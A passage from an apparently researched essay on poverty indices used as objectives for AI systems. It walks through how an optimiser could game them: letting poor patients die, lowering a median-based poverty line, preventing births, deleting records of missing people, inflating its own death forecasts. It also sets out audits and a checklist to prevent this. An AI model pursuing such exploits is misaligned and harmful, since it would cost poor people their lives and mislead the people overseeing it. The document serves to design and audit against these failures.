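Keeping theta below 1 guarantees that preventing a listed person's death improves the account, but the improvement can be very small. At a theta of 0.75, keeping a poor person alive for a year adds 0.25, the same as lifting someone else out of poverty for four months. At 0.95, the survey's median, it adds 0.05, which is less than lifting someone out of poverty for a single month. A system that searches thousands of small transfers will find many that score higher than a clinic that keeps poor people alive.

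Theta also treats all poverty as equally bad, so Sen's objection to the headcount ratio applies. The system could raise its score by taking money from the poorest people to lift others over the poverty line. A designer can prevent this by making the yearly loss rise with the poverty gap, as long as that loss stays below 1 even for someone with no income. Severe pain still needs to be counted separately.

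If the poverty line depends on the median income, the system can lower the line by reducing middle incomes. In the ten-person example, a line at 60% of the median is 9, and two people are poor. If the people on 12, 14 and 16 all fall to 9, the median becomes 9 and the line falls to 5.4. Only the person on 2 is still poor, so the poverty rate has halved, although three people have lost income and nobody has gained any. When the poverty rate is a target, the line should change only with prices, which an independent statistics office should measure.

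Letting the system learn theta from public opinion would create another opening for manipulation. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that people could manipulate a society's combined values to bias an AI system that follows them. A system that both surveys the public and acts on the answers could shift those values itself, even by accident, because its policies affect what people think of poverty and who is alive to answer. People outside the system should set theta and decide when to revise it.

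### Births and the critical level

A fixed list of people leaves out children born later. If their deaths don't lower the system's score, it may cut spending on maternity wards. Counting these children means again having to choose a critical level, which is easy to do by accident.

The account so far has counted losses. It could equally count welfare, scoring a year out of poverty as 1, a year in poverty as 0.25 (at a theta of 0.75) and a year dead as 0. The two versions always rank programmes in the same order for a fixed list of people, but they disagree about births. A child born into poverty improves the welfare version by adding 0.25 a year, but worsens the loss version by adding 0.75 a year. The loss version is a critical-level sum with a level of 1 for each year.

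The welfare version allows replacement, since the yearly score is unchanged if a poor person dies and an extra child is born into poverty. The loss version has an even worse incentive, because preventing one birth into poverty is rewarded as much as preventing the deaths of three poor people. A level between 0 and 1 changes the size of these rewards but can't remove both for everyone.

A designer who doesn't want the system to favor more or fewer births can fix the number of births used in its objective. Before the system acts, someone else forecasts how many children will be born in each income group. The objective then multiplies the average result for the children actually born in each group by the forecast number. Each child's death still counts, but changing the number of births in a group doesn't by itself change the score. The system could still raise its score by preventing the births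 of children likely to fall ill, because that would improve the group's average. Decisions about contraception, fertility treatment and family benefits should therefore stay with people.

### Axioms as automated tests

A computer can run the removal test on every person in a million simulated populations. It can also search for the group whose deaths would most improve the score. This is a better test than removing people at random because a capable system will carry out much the same search.

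The rules have to suit a measure used as a target, though. Lefebvre and colleagues' Robustness to Mortality Changes requires measured poverty to stay the same when survival worsens. A measure that meets this requirement gives a clinic no credit for preventing deaths. A target's score should instead get worse when more people die and nothing else changes.

Baland and colleagues' rule about groups is also a useful test. If one group becomes worse off and nobody else is affected, the whole population's score should get worse. A program can look for violations by changing one person from poor to dead in many different populations. The average of the poverty rate and the death rate fails this test.

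A test should cover more than one year, because PALE gives the right result in the year when half the poor die and the wrong one only afterwards. The tester should simulate the deaths, return death rates to normal, and then, at every later date, compare the population's score to what it would have been without the deaths. If the score is ever higher with the deaths, the system can gain from them by waiting.

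The choice of which rules to test can't be automated. No measure can satisfy replication invariance, population focus and monotonicity together, so testing for all three would reject every measure. The tests also examine only the formula, and many exits happen before it runs. If software deletes a referral after 180 days, the objective receives a table with no trace of it and passes. An auditor therefore has to run some tests on the whole system, for example by entering invented patients and checking that they are still there a year later.

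### A firm limit on deaths

Some designers would rather not weigh deaths against income. They could tell the system to minimize poverty but forbid it to let deaths exceed a limit. No gain in income could then justify exceeding that limit.

However, the original fault remains when deaths are within the limit. With a limit of 40, doing nothing and paying cash are both allowed in the example, and a system that minimizes the headcount ratio still prefers either to the clinic. With a limit of 25, a system that can split the budget will prevent 15 deaths and then stop, because each further life saved makes the score worse.

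Setting the limit as low as possible also has a drawback. Decerf and colleagues note that during the pandemic, the governor of New York called human life priceless and France's president promised to protect people whatever the cost. They object that giving life absolute priority makes any material loss acceptable if it saves lives. A system that followed this rule literally would spend everything above subsistence on tiny reductions in the risk of death.

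A limit on deaths can also forbid changes that save lives overall. Suppose moving a clinic from a village to a town would cause 5 deaths in the village and prevent 30 in the town. A limit for each district would block the move, while a limit on the total would allow it and give the villagers no protection.

A limit on deaths that the system causes may not count deaths that occur because it never opened a clinic. A limit on all deaths includes them, but requires a forecast of how many people would have died anyway. If the system makes the forecast, it can loosen the limit by predicting more deaths. It may also meet the limit by sending dying patients to another district or by losing their records.

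A limit works better alongside the fixed list than in place of it. With the list, the system gets credit for every death it prevents, and the limit catches errors in that accounting. If an independent forecast shows deaths rising in any group, the system stops and a person decides. The clinic could then still move if someone could justify the move to the villagers.

### Should the objective be uncertain?

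The computer scientist Peter Eckersley (2018) argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a strict objective function, because impossibility theorems in population ethics show that any complete ranking of populations violates some strong moral intuition. He proposes uncertain objectives instead, which could be partial rankings that leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, or probabilities spread over several complete rankings.

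Eckersley shows that the theorems imply a minimum amount of uncertainty. One example is the proof that leads from ten billion excellent lives to a trillion barely good ones. No consistent, complete ranking can respect its assumptions about adding good lives and about equality and still put the ten billion people first. Each such ranking breaks at least one of these three judgements. If a system spreads its probability over many rankings, the three chances of being broken therefore add up to at least 100%, so at least one judgement has a chance of a third or more of being broken. With n judgements in conflict, this minimum chance is 1/n.

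The argument has found support. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* lists Eckersley among the critics of treating human preferences as a function to optimize, and *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats the theorems when discussing whether people can control AI. But the theorems apply only when outcomes differ in how many people ever live, so they matter once a system can influence births but give it no reason to doubt that letting the 40 patients die is bad.

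Uncertainty about theta also has no effect if the system averages over it. If the system gives equal probability to a theta of 0.5 and a theta of 1, each programme's average score is the same as its score at 0.75, because the account is linear in theta. The system therefore acts as if it were certain of 0.75. If it gave equal probability to 0.75 and 1.5, it would act on 1.125 and treat the clinic as harmful. Including an extreme view out of modesty can therefore bring back the mortality paradox.

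A partial ranking avoids averaging. If theta could be anything between 0 and 1, both programmes are at least as good as no action, and neither is always better than the other. A system that does nothing when it can't decide would choose an option that is never better than either programme. It should instead rule out inaction and ask a person to choose between cash and the clinic.

Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, favour a moral parliament, in which rival moral theories bargain or vote. Eckersley had already argued in 2018 that such a parliament doesn't escape the theorems. That is right if the parliament has to produce a complete and consistent ranking. It could leave some questions open, but somebody would still have to answer them. People can't satisfy all the theorems' conditions either, but leaving the choice to them has an advantage, because they can explain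 it and voters can replace them.

Eckersley also offered two conjectures about how uncertain objectives relate to severe unintended consequences from AI systems. For welfare measures, the case for leaving births unranked is strong even without these conjectures, but the case for uncertainty about deaths is weak.

### Models that follow written principles

Developers train many AI systems in 2026 to follow written principles rather than a single formula, so a model might detect that a poverty target is faulty before acting on it.

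OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to judge situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimizing harm includes respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) likewise gives reasons for the conduct it asks of Claude models, with firm rules for some high-stakes cases.

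Suppose an official asks such a model to spend the budget so that the poverty rate falls as far as possible. A model that follows the Spec should notice that the official probably doesn't want patients to die, explain why the clinic scores badly, and ask what to do. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the Spec criticizes models that follow instructions "only literally" but also warns them against privately deciding what someone really wants. The Spec tells them to check when a person might not endorse a request on reflection.

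This would probably catch the fault in a case as plain as the clinic, but it would not necessarily change the decision. Mowshowitz reads the Spec as telling the model to warn people about a mistake but let them make it. Users can now explicitly override the rule about controlling and communicating side effects. An official whose job depends on the poverty rate could hear the warning and still tell the model to go ahead, unless another rule against harm applied.

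Other cases are much harder to spot. A model that divides money among thousands of districts may be given only a table of costs and predicted poverty rates. The predictions could show that clinics raise poverty but not that they do so by keeping people alive, so each decision would look like a sensible response to the data.

The model may not make the decisions itself. If an official asks it to write a program that minimizes the headcount ratio, the program will follow the formula without applying the model's principles. The new Spec tells models not to get around restrictions by delegating, which should help if the model has already identified the target as harmful. Using the index as a training reward carries a different risk, because the model could learn to raise the score regardless of the written principles.

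OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the revised Spec, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). Even a model that did would be a poor substitute for a sound objective, because it would have to detect the fault in the index every time, while the designer can correct the index once.

An auditor can measure how often it does. One version of the test tells the model that the clinic saves 30 lives. Another gives it only the predicted poverty rates and leaves the deaths in a separate file that it can open. The difference between the two results shows how much the model's judgement depends on someone pointing out the problem.

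### A checklist for designers and auditors

The order matters, because a fault in an early step can invalidate the later ones.

1. State how the objective should rank the same person as non-poor, poor and dead. For a target, death should normally come last, and any exception needs a separate justification.
2. List everything the system can influence, including deaths, births, migration, records, enrolment, prices and the poverty line.
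3. Run the removal and three-status tests on individuals and on the groups whose removal would help the score most. Recompute the poverty line and household incomes each time.
4. Simulate a wave of deaths followed by a return to normal. Reject the objective if the score is ever higher than it would have been without the deaths.
5. Have someone outside the system list the people it will affect before it acts, and follow all of them, including those who die or leave.
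6. Fix theta, the poverty line, any incomes assigned to the dead and the forecast of births. Let the system propose changes to these but not make them.
7. Credit the years that survivors can expect to live after the account closes.
8. Pay an independent agency to trace a random sample of missing people.
9. Repeat the main decisions across the plausible range of theta. Where the best option changes, rule out options that are never better than another and let a person choose among the rest.
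10. Set limits on predicted deaths, for the whole population and for each vulnerable group, that stop the system until someone has reviewed the decision.
11. If a language model is involved, test whether it objects to a bad index when the deaths are in plain view and when it has to look for them.
12. Once the system is running, compare its score with death records, birth records and counts of people leaving that it can't edit. If the score improves while deaths or departures rise, suspend it and find out who is missing.
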